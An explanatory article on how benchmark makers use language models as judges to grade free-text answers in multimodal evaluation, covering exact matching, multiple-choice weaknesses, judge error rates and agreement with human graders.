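# Language models as judges of answer correctness in multimodal evaluation

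## Free-text answers and why exact matching misgrades them

A multimodal model is an AI system that takes images, video or audio as input along with text. Developers compare such models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with labelled answers. A typical item pairs a photograph with a question such as "Where is the hydrant?" The model replies in its own words, and a grader decides whether this candidate answer agrees with the reference answer, the correct answer that comes with the benchmark. Benchmarks contain thousands of items, so paying people to grade every reply is slow and expensive. From 2023 on, many benchmark makers used a second language model as the grader. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, did much of this grading at first, and newer models do it now. The main argument for using language models is that exact matching, the much simpler method they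 replaced, misgrades free-text answers.

### Exact matching and VQA Accuracy

The simpler method is exact matching. A program tidies up the candidate and reference answers and gives credit only if the two strings are identical. This takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time.

Its best-known form comes from visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering a free-form question about an image. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, built a dataset for the task with about 250,000 images and 760,000 questions. They expected people to disagree, since "white", "tan" and "off-white" may all be right for the same question, so they collected ten answers to each question from ten different workers. Their metric, now usually called VQA Accuracy, is

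$$\text{accuracy} = \min\left(\frac{n}{3},\ 1\right)$$

where n is the number of workers who gave exactly the candidate answer. Three matching workers earn full credit and one earns a third.

According to VQA's *Results Format Overview*, the official scoring code puts answers in lower case, turns number words into digits, drops "a", "an" and "the", and replaces most punctuation with spaces before comparing them. It also averages the score over all ten ways of leaving one worker out, to keep machine scores comparable with human ones. If one worker's answer matches, the nine subsets that include that worker score 1/3 and the tenth scores 0, so the average is 0.3. Two matches give 0.6, three give 0.9, and four or more give 1.

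*Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal, 2023) gives an example of a right answer that scores zero. The question is "What is ironic about this photo?" and the photo shows a boat standing on a street. The workers wrote "boat is on land", "boat on dry land", "no water" and similar phrases. BLIP-2, a vision-language model, answered "there is a boat on the street". The clean-up turns this into "there is boat on street", which matches none of the ten references exactly, so n = 0 and the score is 0, the same as for a completely wrong answer. In another example, the model was asked which country's flag the picture showed. It answered "american" and scored 0 because the workers had written "usa" and "united states of america".

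VQA Accuracy worked acceptably for years because developers trained their models on answers from the same dataset they tested on, so the models learned the workers' terse style. Mañas and colleagues argue that the metric stopped working well once people began testing general-purpose models that had never seen that dataset. Some developers responded by changing their models' output to suit the metric, though it seems more sensible to change the metric.

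The metric can also be too generous. The survey *Visual Question Answering* (2016) points out that "left" and "right" can both earn credit on the same question if the workers disagreed. Answering "yes" to every yes/no question scores 71%, when a fair score would be near 50%, because "yes" earns credit whenever a few of the ten workers said it.

### What people accepted and the metric rejected

Mañas and colleagues found that, for the four models they tested, VQA Accuracy rejected good answers far more often than it accepted bad ones. They collected about 22,100 answers that the models had given on three VQA datasets, and five crowd workers graded each answer as correct or incorrect while looking at the image. In 3,601 cases (16.33%), at least four of the five accepted an answer that VQA Accuracy had scored below 0.5. In 379 cases (1.72%), the metric gave a high score to an answer that people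 rejected.

To find out why, they sorted 400 such rejected answers by hand, 100 from each of four model-dataset pairs. The examples below show a model's answer alongside the reference answer.

| Reason for the mismatch | Example | Share of the 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Several valid answers, on different aspects of the scene | "What are the sticks for?": balance / pushing | 34.25% |
| More or less detail, or more or fewer words | "What color are the flowers?": pink / pink and orange and red | 27.75% |
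| Synonym or near-synonym | no entry / do not enter | 21.0% |
| Vague question, or a very generic answer | "How many sheep are there?": many | 18.0% |
| The human graders were wrong | | 8.25% |
| Same word stem, or different formatting | rectangular / rectangle | 5.75% |
| Broader or narrower term | vegetables / carrots | 5.0% |
| The model answered "unknown" | | 3.75% |
| The question could refer to several objects | billboard / street sign | 2.0% |

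The shares add up to 125.75%, so some answers fell into more than one category.

Better clean-up would fix only the word-stem and formatting cases, about one in seventeen. A good thesaurus might handle many of the synonyms. No string-matching rule can fix the largest category, because ten workers will never list every acceptable answer to a question about ski poles. These figures are rough, because the metric was right and the people were wrong in 8.25% of the cases, and agreement among the crowd workers was modest (Krippendorff's alpha of 62, where 100 is perfect). Mañas and colleagues attribute the disagreement largely to ambiguous questions and answers.

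The tested models were also from 2023 or earlier and mostly gave short answers. Newer models write more, which makes the problem worse. *MemLens* (2026), a benchmark of long-term memory in multimodal models, avoids string matching for its main score because models often wrap the right answer in several sentences of reasoning, and because the answers include counts, dates, prices and rankings. In medicine, *MMBU* (2026) notes that exact matching can reject a correct diagnosis that uses a different term for the same condition.

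A low score under exact matching can also mean that the answers were wrong. *Eye-Q* (2026) asks models to find the phrase hidden in a picture puzzle. To check whether the failed answers were near misses, it compared them with the correct phrases by embedding similarity, a numerical measure of closeness in meaning. Most of the values were low, meaning the models had not solved the puzzles. Exact matching may work well enough when a question has one correct phrase.

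### Why similarity scores do not repair it

Word-overlap metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which come from machine translation and summarization, give partial credit by counting the words and runs of words that two texts share. But shared words are an unreliable sign of shared meaning. "The man on the left" and "the man on the right" share four words out of five, while "field" and "plains" share none. For single-word answers, these metrics reduce to exact matching, and Agrawal and colleagues report that 89.32% of answers in the original VQA data were one word long.

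Embedding metrics represent each word or sentence as a list of numbers and measure how close two lists are. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. "Left" and "right" appear in nearly the same sentences, so the metric rates them as similar even when one is the right answer and the other is wrong. Agrawal and colleagues rejected Word2Vec, an early embedding method, for this reason in 2015, and *StaR-KVQA* (2025) gives the same reason for staying with VQA Accuracy. Newer embeddings of whole sentences have trouble distinguishing "there is a dog" from "there is no dog". The two embedding metrics that Mañas and colleagues tried also tracked human grades less closely overall than VQA Accuracy did.

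### Why benchmark makers do not simply use multiple choice

Multiple choice makes grading easier, because a program only has to check which letter the model picked, but it also changes what the test measures. Agrawal and colleagues offered a version of their test with 18 options per question, and many of the most-used multimodal benchmarks today are multiple choice. *OVO-S-Bench* (2026), a test of spatial understanding in video, uses the format because its scores are deterministic and reproducible.

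Multiple-choice options leak information about the correct answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to pick the right option from the options alone. On MMMU-Pro, a visual benchmark with ten options per question, it scored 51% without seeing the image or the question, where chance is 10%. The wrong options evidently differ from the right ones in ways a model can learn. Chandak and colleagues' broader complaint is that telling a right answer from a few wrong ones is easier than producing it, and most people use these models to produce answers.

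Removing the answer options lowers scores, sometimes by a lot. When *DatBench* (DatologyAI team, 2026) removed them from AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, average accuracy across 27 fairly small models fell from 77.56% to 40.53%. In *OVO-S-Bench*, GPT-5.4 scored 55.5% with options and 45.0% without on the same 200 items.

When accuracy drops without answer options, some of the drop can come from strict grading rather than from losing the chance to guess. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, tested Gemini 3.6 Flash on six video benchmarks. On EgoSchema, it scored 80.6% with options and either 22.6% or 30.2% without them, depending on which of two language models graded the answers. When another language model matched the same free-text answers to the nearest option, accuracy rose to 73.9%. Most of the apparent loss on EgoSchema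 therefore seems to come from strict grading, although nearest-option matching can also reward a vague answer. On Video-MME v2, the same matching brought accuracy to only 49.3%, against 68.2% with options. Because the size of the gap depends on both the benchmark and the grader, a single figure for "inflation" from multiple choice is hard to defend.

Minor formatting choices in multiple-choice questions can greatly change a model's measured accuracy. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) wrote the same questions in 48 formats that differed only in details such as "A." versus "(a)" and commas versus line breaks. On one dataset, the accuracy of LLaVA-OV, one of their seven models, differed by nearly 50 percentage points between formats, which moved it from second-lowest to first place. They also ranked the models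 by free-text answers and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.09, 0.52 and 0.67 on three datasets. Part of that disagreement may come from the language model that graded the free-text answers, since Rosenthal and colleagues did not check its grades systematically.

Multiple choice doesn't fully avoid the problem of reading free text either, because some models ramble instead of giving a letter. Hasan and Lwowski (2026), in *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, describe a model that was asked a yes-or-no question about whether an industrial part was defective and replied "The object is a nail." The benchmark's scoring code picked the option with the most similar spelling, which was "Yes", and marked the reply correct. Switching between this rule and one that marks unreadable replies wrong moved accuracy by 21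 to 22 points on identical outputs for two of the five open models they tested, but changed nothing for the three that reliably gave a letter.

Models can answer many free-text questions without seeing the image, a problem often raised against multiple choice. Gemini 3.6 Flash kept about half its multiple-choice accuracy when Piercy and colleagues withheld the video. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that four leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average across six benchmarks without any images, and the effect appeared across several kinds of question. The DatologyAI team found that models could answer over 70% of the items in VQAv2, a free-text dataset, with no image. For example, a model asked the color of a toilet can say "white" and usually be right.

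Some researchers prefer to repair the multiple-choice format rather than abandon it. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) pools the options of several questions about the same material, so that a model must find each answer in a longer list. On text-only benchmarks this lowered every reported score, for instance from 72.5% to 51.8% for one model on MMLU-Pro. Another repair, circular evaluation, shows the options in every rotation and gives credit only if the model is right each time. Both methods keep scoring mechanical but still test whether a model can choose an answer rather than produce one.

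### The judge and its two kinds of error

Benchmarks with free-text answers therefore need a grader that can recognize a paraphrase. *C3PO* (Mukherjee, Negi and colleagues, 2026), which tests video, audio, image and text understanding, avoids multiple choice because models can guess the answer or find it by elimination. Its grading program tries an exact match first. If that fails, a language model decides whether the candidate and reference answers mean the same thing and returns "Yes" or "No".

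A language model that grades answers is called the judge, and the model that wrote the answers is the tested model. The judge's decision on a candidate answer is the verdict, usually yes (correct) or no (incorrect). The judging prompt is the instructions and text that the judge receives. Terms vary in the literature. Chandak and colleagues call grading against a reference "answer matching" and mostly keep "LLM-as-a-judge" for a model that assesses an answer without a reference.

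A yes-or-no verdict can go wrong in two ways.

| | Verdict: yes | Verdict: no |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer is right** | correct acceptance | false rejection |
| **The answer is wrong** | false acceptance | correct rejection |

The false rejection rate, r, is the share of right answers that the judge marks incorrect. The false acceptance rate, f, is the share of wrong answers that it marks correct. Suppose a tested model gives 600 right answers and 400 wrong ones, and the judge rejects 30 of the right ones and accepts 40 of the wrong ones. Then r = 30/600 = 5% and f = 40/400 = 10%. The 16.33% that Mañas and colleagues found for VQA Accuracy is a share of all answers, right and wrong, so the metric's false rejection rate on that data must be higher.

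Exact matching mostly produces false rejections, as in the example of the boat on the street. A judge can correct many of these, but it is more likely to accept wrong answers. In tests by Mañas and colleagues, GPT-3.5 accepted "sink" as the answer to "What is this kind of sink called?"

"Right" and "wrong" in the table mean what careful human graders would decide. Faulty reference answers are a separate problem, and a judge that grades faithfully against one will repeat the error in its grades. Such faults are not rare. Piercy and colleagues had people recheck LVBench, a benchmark of long videos, and corrected 20.5% of its answer keys.

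## How a language model grades one answer

*Video-ChatGPT* (Maaz, Rasheed and colleagues, 2023) introduced a grading procedure that other developers of video models soon reused. The paper compared Video-ChatGPT, a model that holds conversations about videos, with rival models on four sets of free-text questions, using GPT-3.5 to grade the answers.

### One question through the Video-ChatGPT procedure

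One clip in their paper shows a man playing the bagpipes to a group of people on a couch. Suppose the question is "What is the man playing?" and the reference answer is "bagpipes". The tested model replies, "He is playing a set of pipes for his friends."

MBZUAI Oryx's *Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Video-based Conversational Models*, the code's documentation, describes grading in two steps. First, the tested model answers every question and a script saves the answers to a file. Then a second script sends each answer to OpenAI's model, along with the question and the reference answer.

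Each request to the judge has a system message and a user message. The system message instructs the judge to decide whether the candidate answer matches the reference answer in meaning, counting synonyms and paraphrases as matches. The user message contains the question, both answers, and instructions to return "yes" or "no" and a whole-number score from 0 to 5, in a fixed format and without explanation. For the bagpipes question, the judge might return "yes" and a 4.

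The script names the judge only as gpt-3.5-turbo, without a release date, so two people who run it months apart may get different releases. It also sets no temperature or token limit, so OpenAI's defaults apply. The scale is a little unclear too, since Maaz and colleagues give it as 1 to 5, while *MovieChat* (2024), which applies the method to its own video model, describes an integer from 0 to 5.

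After grading every answer, the script counts the verdicts:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of "yes" verdicts}}{\text{number of "yes" and "no" verdicts}}$$

The 0 to 5 scores are averaged separately from accuracy, and a difference in accuracy may not show up in the average score. Video-ChatGPT averaged 2.8 on both MSRVTT-QA and ActivityNet-QA, two of the four question sets, but its accuracy was 49.3% on the first and 35.2% on the second. The judge must also have given rejected answers a fair amount of partial credit. Even if every accepted answer on ActivityNet-QA scored a 5, the rejected ones must have averaged about 1.6 for the overall average to be 2.8.

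In their comparison, Maaz and colleagues list an accuracy but no score for FrozenBiLM, an older model, so its figures probably came from a different grader. Some of the gap between FrozenBiLM's 16.8% on MSRVTT-QA and Video-ChatGPT's 49.3% may therefore be due to more lenient grading of Video-ChatGPT's answers.

### A judge that cannot see the video

The judge in this procedure receives no frames or sound, so its only information about the clip comes from the question and the reference answer. It can decide whether "a set of pipes" means bagpipes, but it cannot check whether the man was playing for friends or for strangers.

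Most later designs also give the judge only text, even when it could process images. *FRAMES2LORA* (Suri, Baskar and Manocha, 2026) presents a way of storing a video in a small add-on to a model's weights. It grades the model's answers with Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, but gives this judge only text. *MovieRecapsQA* (Shaar, Thymes and colleagues) explains that judges rarely get the video because processing a whole film takes a lot of computation and the judge would first have to find the relevant moment.

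An advantage of grading from text is that the judge doesn't need to be able to answer the question. *VideoGAIA* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests models on tasks that require both watching a video and searching the web. GPT-5.5 solved only 53.14% of these tasks, yet it also served as the judge. One of the tested models needed several searches and a second look at the footage to work out that a motorcycle in a video has a 249 cc engine, but the judge only has to compare "249 cc" with the reference answer.

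The disadvantage is that the judge treats the reference as correct, so a wrong reference leads it to reject the right answer and accept any answer that repeats the mistake. How often this happens depends on how carefully people checked the references. In *Large Language Models as Automated Aligners for Benchmarking Vision-Language Models*, Ji, Ge and colleagues (2023) built the benchmark Auto-Bench by having GPT-4 write questions and answers without seeing the images, using only text descriptions of them (captions, object positions, relationships between objects and any visible writing). People who reviewed 800 samples found the answer appropriate in 84.5% of cases. On the unfiltered data, a model that answered everything correctly could therefore lose up to 15.5 percentage points. Ji and colleagues had people select about 28,500 better items for the actual test.

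Shared mistakes could also favor some models over others. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that some models they tested had been trained on text written by language models. Such a model might repeat the kinds of errors GPT-4 makes, and a judge relying on GPT-4's references would mark those errors correct. Ji and colleagues consider the comparison fair because their data differ substantially from earlier datasets.

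A reference can also be correct but incomplete. When a question has several valid answers and the reference gives only one, the judge has to use general knowledge to accept the others, and general knowledge doesn't cover what happened in a particular video. References can go out of date too. On one VideoGAIA question, Gemini-3.1-Pro relied on a recent web snippet about who owned a company, while the reference was "NBCUniversal (Comcast)". Zhang and colleagues count this as the model's error, and it may well be one. But if ownership had changed since they wrote the reference, the judge could not have detected the change.

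Invented details are even harder to grade. Mukherjee and colleagues show an item from their benchmark, C3PO, in which a man drops a television. According to the reference, he lost his grip and balance while lifting it. Gemini-3.1-Pro answered that he lost his grip and dropped it after taking one hand off to swat at an insect, but the swatting never happened. The answer matches the reference on the lost grip, and nothing in the reference rules out an insect, so a judge reading only text could reasonably accept the answer.

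### What the judge returns

Benchmark makers have changed almost every part of the 2023 procedure. The table lists the main designs, what each seems meant to prevent, and its drawbacks. Few benchmark makers state their reasons, so the middle column is partly inference.

| Design | Error it is meant to prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| True or false, with reasons | Verdicts that nobody can check | Longer replies |
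| Three-point rating | All-or-nothing grading of incomplete answers | The total is no longer a share of right answers |
| 0 to 5 score with a cut-off | Full credit for partly right answers | The verdict can hang on one point |
| Several separate ratings | Confusing a wrong answer with an incomplete one | Clear but wrong answers gain points |
| One-character verdict | Replies that a program cannot read | No reasons to inspect |
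| Extract the answer, then compare | Rejecting a right answer inside a long reply | The judge may infer an answer the model never gave |
| Exact match first | Rejecting an answer identical to the reference | No protection against false acceptance |
| Aliases or rules for each question | Rejecting valid answers that the reference omits | Work for people |
| Added facts or captions | Dependence on a single reference answer | Gaps and mistakes in the added text |
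| Images, sound or video for the judge | Grading without evidence | The judge may misread the evidence |

The three-point rating comes from Mañas and colleagues, who called their judge LAVE. A 1 means incorrect, a 3 means correct, and a 2 covers ambiguous or incomplete answers and earns half credit. The middle rating suits an answer like "pink" for flowers that the reference describes as "pink and orange and red". But half credit makes the benchmark score harder to interpret, because a total of 60% could mean that 60 answers in 100 were correct, or that 20 were correct and the other 80 earned half credit.

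*Towards Video Thinking Test* (Zhang, Chew and colleagues, 2025) uses a text model, Qwen2.5-72B, to score each answer from 0 to 5 and counts only scores above 3 as correct. A judge that tends to give 3s where another gives 4s would therefore lower every model's accuracy. The judge's mistakes have a larger effect on the benchmark's robustness score, which measures how often a model that answers a video's main question correctly also answers all four variants correctly. The judge grades the three open-ended variants. If it wrongly rejected 5% of right answers, and its errors were independent, about 14% of fully correct sets of variants would lose credit.

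Separate ratings keep more information, but averaging them can distort the result. In *MMOU* (Goel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long videos with sound, GPT-5 rates each free-text answer from 1 to 5 on correctness, completeness, faithfulness (whether it avoids unsupported claims) and clarity. The overall score is

$$0.5 \times \text{correctness} + \frac{0.5}{3}\,(\text{completeness} + \text{faithfulness} + \text{clarity})$$

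Audio Flamingo 3, which processes only sound, scored 1.77 for correctness but 4.03 for clarity, which helped raise its overall score to 2.37. The weighting also reversed the order of two versions of Qwen3-Omni. The "Thinking" version was slightly more correct than the "Instruct" version (2.31 against 2.27) and more complete, but it scored lower overall (2.66 against 2.86) because it lost points on faithfulness and clarity. The correctness column is more useful than the overall score for readers who mainly want to know which model gives right answers.

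Other designs keep a simple verdict, and some also ask the judge to explain it. In Auto-Bench, GPT-3.5 Turbo returns true or false with its reasons, using a separate prompt for each ability being tested. The reasons let a person check a surprising verdict. They can also improve the verdict, but only if the judge writes them first, because a language model produces its reply one token at a time and cannot revise what it has already written. Mañas and colleagues therefore asked for the reasons before the rating.

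VideoGAIA has GPT-5.5 return a single character, 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect, with no explanation. This output uses few tokens and is hard for a program to misread. The lack of an explanation probably matters less here than elsewhere, because the reference answers average under four tokens. If GPT-5.5 is unavailable or keeps returning nothing, DeepSeek-V4-Pro grades the answer instead, so one leaderboard may contain verdicts from two judges.

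### Steps before the comparison

Suri and colleagues have the judge first extract the tested model's answer from its reply and then compare only that answer with the reference, to avoid penalizing long replies that contain the right answer. The judge scores the extracted answer from 0 to 5, and a reply that describes the right scene without answering the question is supposed to score low.

On ActivityNet-QA, they compared a small model that received the video frames with the same model using their stored version of the video. With the stored version, a word-overlap score fell from 0.197 to 0.023, but the judge's average, rescaled to 0–1, rose from 0.524 to 0.541. Either the model gave equally good answers in very different words, or the judge interpreted its answers generously. The instructions allow the judge to infer a yes or no from a reply that contains neither when the reference is "yes"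 or "no". The two averages alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Exact matching can also serve as a first step, as it does in C3PO. This saves calls to the judge and prevents it from rejecting an exact copy of the reference. It does not reduce false acceptance, because the first step can accept answers but not reject them. If the reference is wrong, an answer that matches it passes without reaching the judge.

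### Giving the judge more to go on

The easiest way to make up for a narrow reference answer is to list other acceptable answers. The VideoGAIA judge receives the reference together with accepted aliases, and its instructions allow abbreviations, translations and rounded numbers. *AutoEval-Video*, a benchmark of open-ended video questions, gives GPT-4 a separate set of grading rules for each question and reports that GPT-4 graded about as accurately as a person under these rules. Unlike a short reference answer, rules can state which details matter and which mistakes to expect, but someone has to write and test them for every question.

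MovieRecapsQA replaces the reference answer with facts about the video. Shaar and colleagues started from YouTube recaps, in which a narrator tells the story of a film over its key scenes. They used GPT-4.1 to break the narration into short statements, such as "Tyler threatens to destroy the narrator's apartment", and to write questions based on them. To grade an answer, they split it into separate claims, which GPT-4.1 mini compares with the facts and the film's subtitles. It then rates the answer from 0 to 5 for factuality and for relevance. An answer can therefore earn credit even if its wording and emphasis differ from anything a reference writer anticipated.

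Shaar and colleagues call the method reference-free, but the facts do much the same job as a reference and can fail in the same ways. The benchmark has two facts per question (16,462 for 8,231 questions). A true claim about the color of a coat counts as unsupported if the narrator never mentioned the coat. This may complicate the paper's finding that proprietary models often scored higher on factuality when they could not see the video. Shaar and colleagues attribute this to poor visual understanding. Another possibility is that models without the video stick to the dialogue, which the judge can check against the subtitles, and make fewer visual claims that it cannot check. The method is also expensive at scale. Scoring seven models on three qualities, including coherence, takes about 173,000 ratings, and Shaar and colleagues chose the smaller judge to save money.

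A detailed caption can stand in for the video in the same way. It covers more than a few facts, but the person or model that wrote it determined what to leave out, and any mistake in it becomes part of the judge's evidence.

Mukherjee and colleagues gave their judge, Qwen3-Omni, the media files. They told it to use the video, images and sound to decide whether the candidate answer refers to the same thing as the reference. This helps when the two answers describe one person or object in different ways. If the reference is "the photographer" and the model answers "the woman on the left", the judge needs the image to tell whether they are the same person. Access to the media could also help with the man who dropped the television, since the judge could look for the insect.

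But the judge then needs to understand the media, and Qwen3-Omni is not very good at that. A version of the same model answered only 43.98% of C3PO's questions correctly. Some items are also designed to mislead. In one, a voice claims that a rider fell because the front of his board snapped off, while the video shows the board's nose digging into the sand. Gemini-3.1-Pro answered in line with the voice. A judge given the same recording could make the same mistake. In this case, a judge given only the text should be able to avoid it, because the reference includes the fact that the board remained intact.

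## How closely the grades agree with human grades

Benchmark makers check a judge by having people grade a sample of the answers it graded and comparing the two sets of verdicts. Published agreement ranges from 63% to 99%. A higher figure does not always mean a better judge, because researchers measured agreement in different ways, picked different kinds of answers and showed their human graders different things.

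### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of answers on which the judge and the human grader give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but two graders who nearly always say yes will agree most of the time even if neither reads the answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the two graders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by luck alone, given how often each grader marks an answer correct. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance.

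Suppose a judge and a person each say yes to 90 of 100 answers, and they agree on 86.

| | Judge: yes | Judge: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person: yes** | 83 | 7 | 90 |
| **Person: no** | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

By chance, both would say yes 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both would say no 1% of the time, so p_e = 0.82 and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.86 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.22$$

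The low kappa reflects a real weakness in the judge. If the person is right every time, the judge accepted seven of the ten wrong answers, so its false acceptance rate f is 70%. Its false rejection rate r is only about 8%. A program that accepted every answer would agree with the person 90% of the time but have a kappa of 0. If the two graders had each accepted 50 answers instead of 90, the same 86% agreement would give a kappa of 0.72, and f and r would both be 14%.

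Some researchers find kappa too harsh when one verdict dominates. In *Rethinking RAG in Long Videos*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of questions about hour-long videos and had two people check whether the right clip contained the answer. Both said yes for 96.9% of the sampled questions, yet kappa was only 0.63. For two other checks, the researchers used Gwet's AC1, which assumes less chance agreement when the verdicts are lopsided. In one of these checks only about 3% of the items were positive, and in the other none were, which leaves kappa undefined. In the earlier example where kappa was 0.22, AC1 would be 0.83. For grading answers, the lower figure seems more useful as a warning, since the judge accepts most wrong answers. Reporting f and r separately would be better than reporting either kappa or AC1.

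*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured how much correcting for chance agreement matters. It tested 21 judges on three text-only benchmarks in which the judge picks the better of two responses, rather than marking one answer right or wrong. On MT-Bench, where experts made the human choices, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 84.9% of the time, but its kappa, the chance-corrected score, was 0.51. For all 21 judges, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points.

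Chance agreement probably doesn't explain the whole gap of 34 to 41 points between raw agreement and kappa. Norman and colleagues put chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third, which would turn 85% agreement into a kappa of 0.78. Their percentage also leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while their kappa seems to include them, and ties are hard to predict. On RewardBench, where every pair has a better response and its position is random, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 10 points on average, close to the 9 or so that the formula predicts. The size of the overstatement depends heavily on the data, so readers can't simply subtract 34 to 41 points from the agreement reported in other studies.

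JudgeBench, the third benchmark, is closer to answer grading because its labels record which response is objectively correct. GPT-4o agreed with 66.7% of those labels (kappa 0.31). Judges that agreed well with the labels on one benchmark didn't always do so on another. By kappa, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues recommend validating a judge on at least two kinds of data, and they warn against applying their results to multimodal judging.

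### GPT-3.5 and the crowd workers

Mañas and colleagues ran the largest human study of a multimodal judge among those discussed here, in which five crowd workers graded each of about 22,100 answers. The study dates from 2023, so its results for GPT-3.5 are now mainly of historical interest, but its design is still worth examining closely.

Mañas and colleagues gave each answer a score of 1 if at least four of the five workers accepted it, 0.5 if two or three did, and 0 otherwise. They converted the judge's three-point ratings to the same scale.

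To compare the two sets of scores, they used Spearman correlation. This measure ranks the answers once by human score and once by the judge's score, gives tied answers the same average rank, and calculates the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{cov}(R_{\text{human}}, R_{\text{judge}})}{\sigma_{R_{\text{human}}}\,\sigma_{R_{\text{judge}}}}$$

Correlation runs from −1 to 1, but Mañas and colleagues multiply it by 100, so a score of 68.9 means a correlation of 0.689, not that 68.9% of the ratings were right. Correlation also does not measure how strict a judge is. A judge that gave full credit to every answer people accepted and half credit to every answer they rejected would correlate perfectly with the human grades, even though it gave points to wrong answers.

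Overall, GPT-3.5 reached 68.9, against 60.1 for VQA Accuracy, the exact-matching metric. The other two judges, Flan-T5 and Vicuna, reached 65.0 and 64.1. "Soft" VQA Accuracy, which gives partial credit for similar spelling and uses no language model, did nearly as well as these two, at 63.9.

Agreement varies widely across the nine combinations of tested model and dataset, which the overall figure does not show. In the table, VQAv2 has ten reference answers per question, VG-QA has only one, and OK-VQA has questions that require outside knowledge. BLIP is an older model that its developers had fine-tuned on one of these datasets.

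| Tested model | Dataset | GPT-3.5 | VQA Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | VQAv2 | 74.3 | 71.5 |
| BLIP-2 | VG-QA | 60.2 | 41.2 |
| BLIP-2 | OK-VQA | 61.5 | 48.7 |
| PromptCap | VQAv2 | 72.0 | 65.8 |
| PromptCap | OK-VQA | 57.4 | 48.2 |
| BLIP (fine-tuned on VG-QA) | VQAv2 | 83.6 | 84.9 |
| BLIP (fine-tuned on VG-QA) | OK-VQA | 70.0 | 70.4 |
| BLIP (fine-tuned on VQAv2) | VG-QA | 58.5 | 41.9 |
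| BLIP (fine-tuned on VQAv2) | OK-VQA | 67.6 | 68.8 |

GPT-3.5 improved agreement with human grades most on VG-QA, where each question has only one reference answer. Exact matching did slightly better in three of the four comparisons on BLIP's answers. Mañas and colleagues attribute this to BLIP's higher share of wrong answers. BLIP's answers averaged 0.53 on the human score, against 0.76 for BLIP-2 and PromptCap. GPT-3.5 sometimes accepted wrong answers, which exact matching rarely does, so GPT-3.5's advantage shrank as the tested model got worse.

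Exact matching also did better than GPT-3.5 on yes/no questions, which made up about an eighth of the data. VQA Accuracy, the exact-matching metric, scored 91.4 on these questions, and GPT-3.5 scored 88.4. One cause was that 38% of them had both "yes" and "no" among the reference answers. On all other questions, GPT-3.5 led by 65.7 to 56.6. A benchmark maker with many yes/no questions could reasonably grade those by exact matching and use the judge for the rest.

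The judge is not given the image, which probably explains some of its disagreements with the workers, but not most. Mañas and colleagues checked 100 answers by hand to see whether they could grade each one from the references alone. They needed the image for 12 and found it helpful for another 11.

### The same judge on two other benchmarks

Two smaller studies also checked GPT-3.5 against people, and they reached very different conclusions.

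Ji and colleagues, who built Auto-Bench, asked trained people to check the judge's verdicts on randomly chosen free-text answers. On average, more than 90% of the verdicts were right, although the figure in the paper's introduction is over 85%. The paper is also inconsistent about the sample size, which is 100 answers in total in one passage and 100 for each ability in another.

Even if the 90% figure is accurate, it is less impressive than it sounds, because the tested models got most questions wrong. The judge marked only about 21% of their perception answers and 13% of their planning answers correct. On data like that, a program that rejected every answer would agree with human graders roughly 80% of the time or more. If the judge and the human graders each accepted 20% of the answers, 90% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.69.

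Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) found much lower agreement in *Assessment of Multimodal Large Language Models in Alignment with Human Values*. Their benchmark, Ch3Ef, tests whether a model is helpful (for example, at reading charts or planning a robot's actions), honest (admitting what it can't know, or correcting a user's false claim) and harmless. They graded 12 models' free-text answers to a little over half of the 1,002 questions by hand. They also gave GPT-3.5 the question, the correct option and the model's answer, and asked it to grade the answer. GPT-3.5's grades matched the human grades for 69.0% of answers to the helpfulness questions, 62.8% for honesty and 83.8% for harmlessness.

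Shi and colleagues report no kappa, but their average scores allow a rough estimate. The acceptance rates below are averages over the 12 models. The last two columns are calculated from them, assuming the agreement figures pool all the models.

| Dimension | People accepted | GPT-3.5 accepted | Agreement | Agreement from rejecting everything | Estimated kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 25% | 22% | 69.0% | 75% | 0.14 |
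| Honest | 57% | 47% | 62.8% | 43% | 0.26 |
| Harmless | 19% | 13% | 83.8% | 81% | 0.40 |

If these estimates are about right, the judge did poorly on all three dimensions, and the 83.8% is high largely because most models failed the harmlessness questions. On the helpful questions, rejecting every answer would have matched the human grades more often than GPT-3.5 did. Yet the average scores on those questions were close, at 25% and 22%, because the judge's false acceptances and false rejections largely cancelled out. Comparing only the average scores would not have revealed the problem.

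GPT-3.5's grading errors did not cancel out for every model. Human graders gave Qwen-VL 83.3% for honesty, the highest score of the 12 models, but GPT-3.5 gave it 55.1%. GPT-3.5 ranked LLaVA-1.5 first, although human graders had scored it ten points below Qwen-VL.

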